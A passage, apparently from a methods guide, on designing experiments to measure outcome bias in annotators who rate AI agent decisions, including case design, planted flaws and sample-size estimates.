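The cases should vary, because the outcome had no effect on Dutch physicians in the headache case and a large effect in the abdominal case. Each file should contain everything the decision maker knew. Otherwise annotators may reasonably use the outcome to infer what is missing, and part of the difference in their ratings may not be bias. Both endings must also be believable. With an AI agent, instead of inventing endings, the developer can often get a real success and a real failure by restarting the agent several times from just after the decision. The developer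 should tell the annotators about the experiment afterwards and keep labels based on invented endings out of the training data.

The same experiment can separate invented errors from selectively noticed ones. The developer puts a known flaw in the decision in half of the cases and keeps the decision sound in the rest. If annotators mark the flaw more often after a failure, they are noticing selectively. If they also report more errors in the sound decisions after a failure, they are inventing some. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who mark the flaw takes about 95 independent judgments per group.

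A study with 141 ratings per group is too small to justify correcting for the bias by adding the measured penalty back to every score that followed a failure. It would estimate the penalty to within about 0.35 points either way, so a measured bias of 0.5 could reflect a true bias anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. The correction would also leave the error marks and written reasons unchanged.
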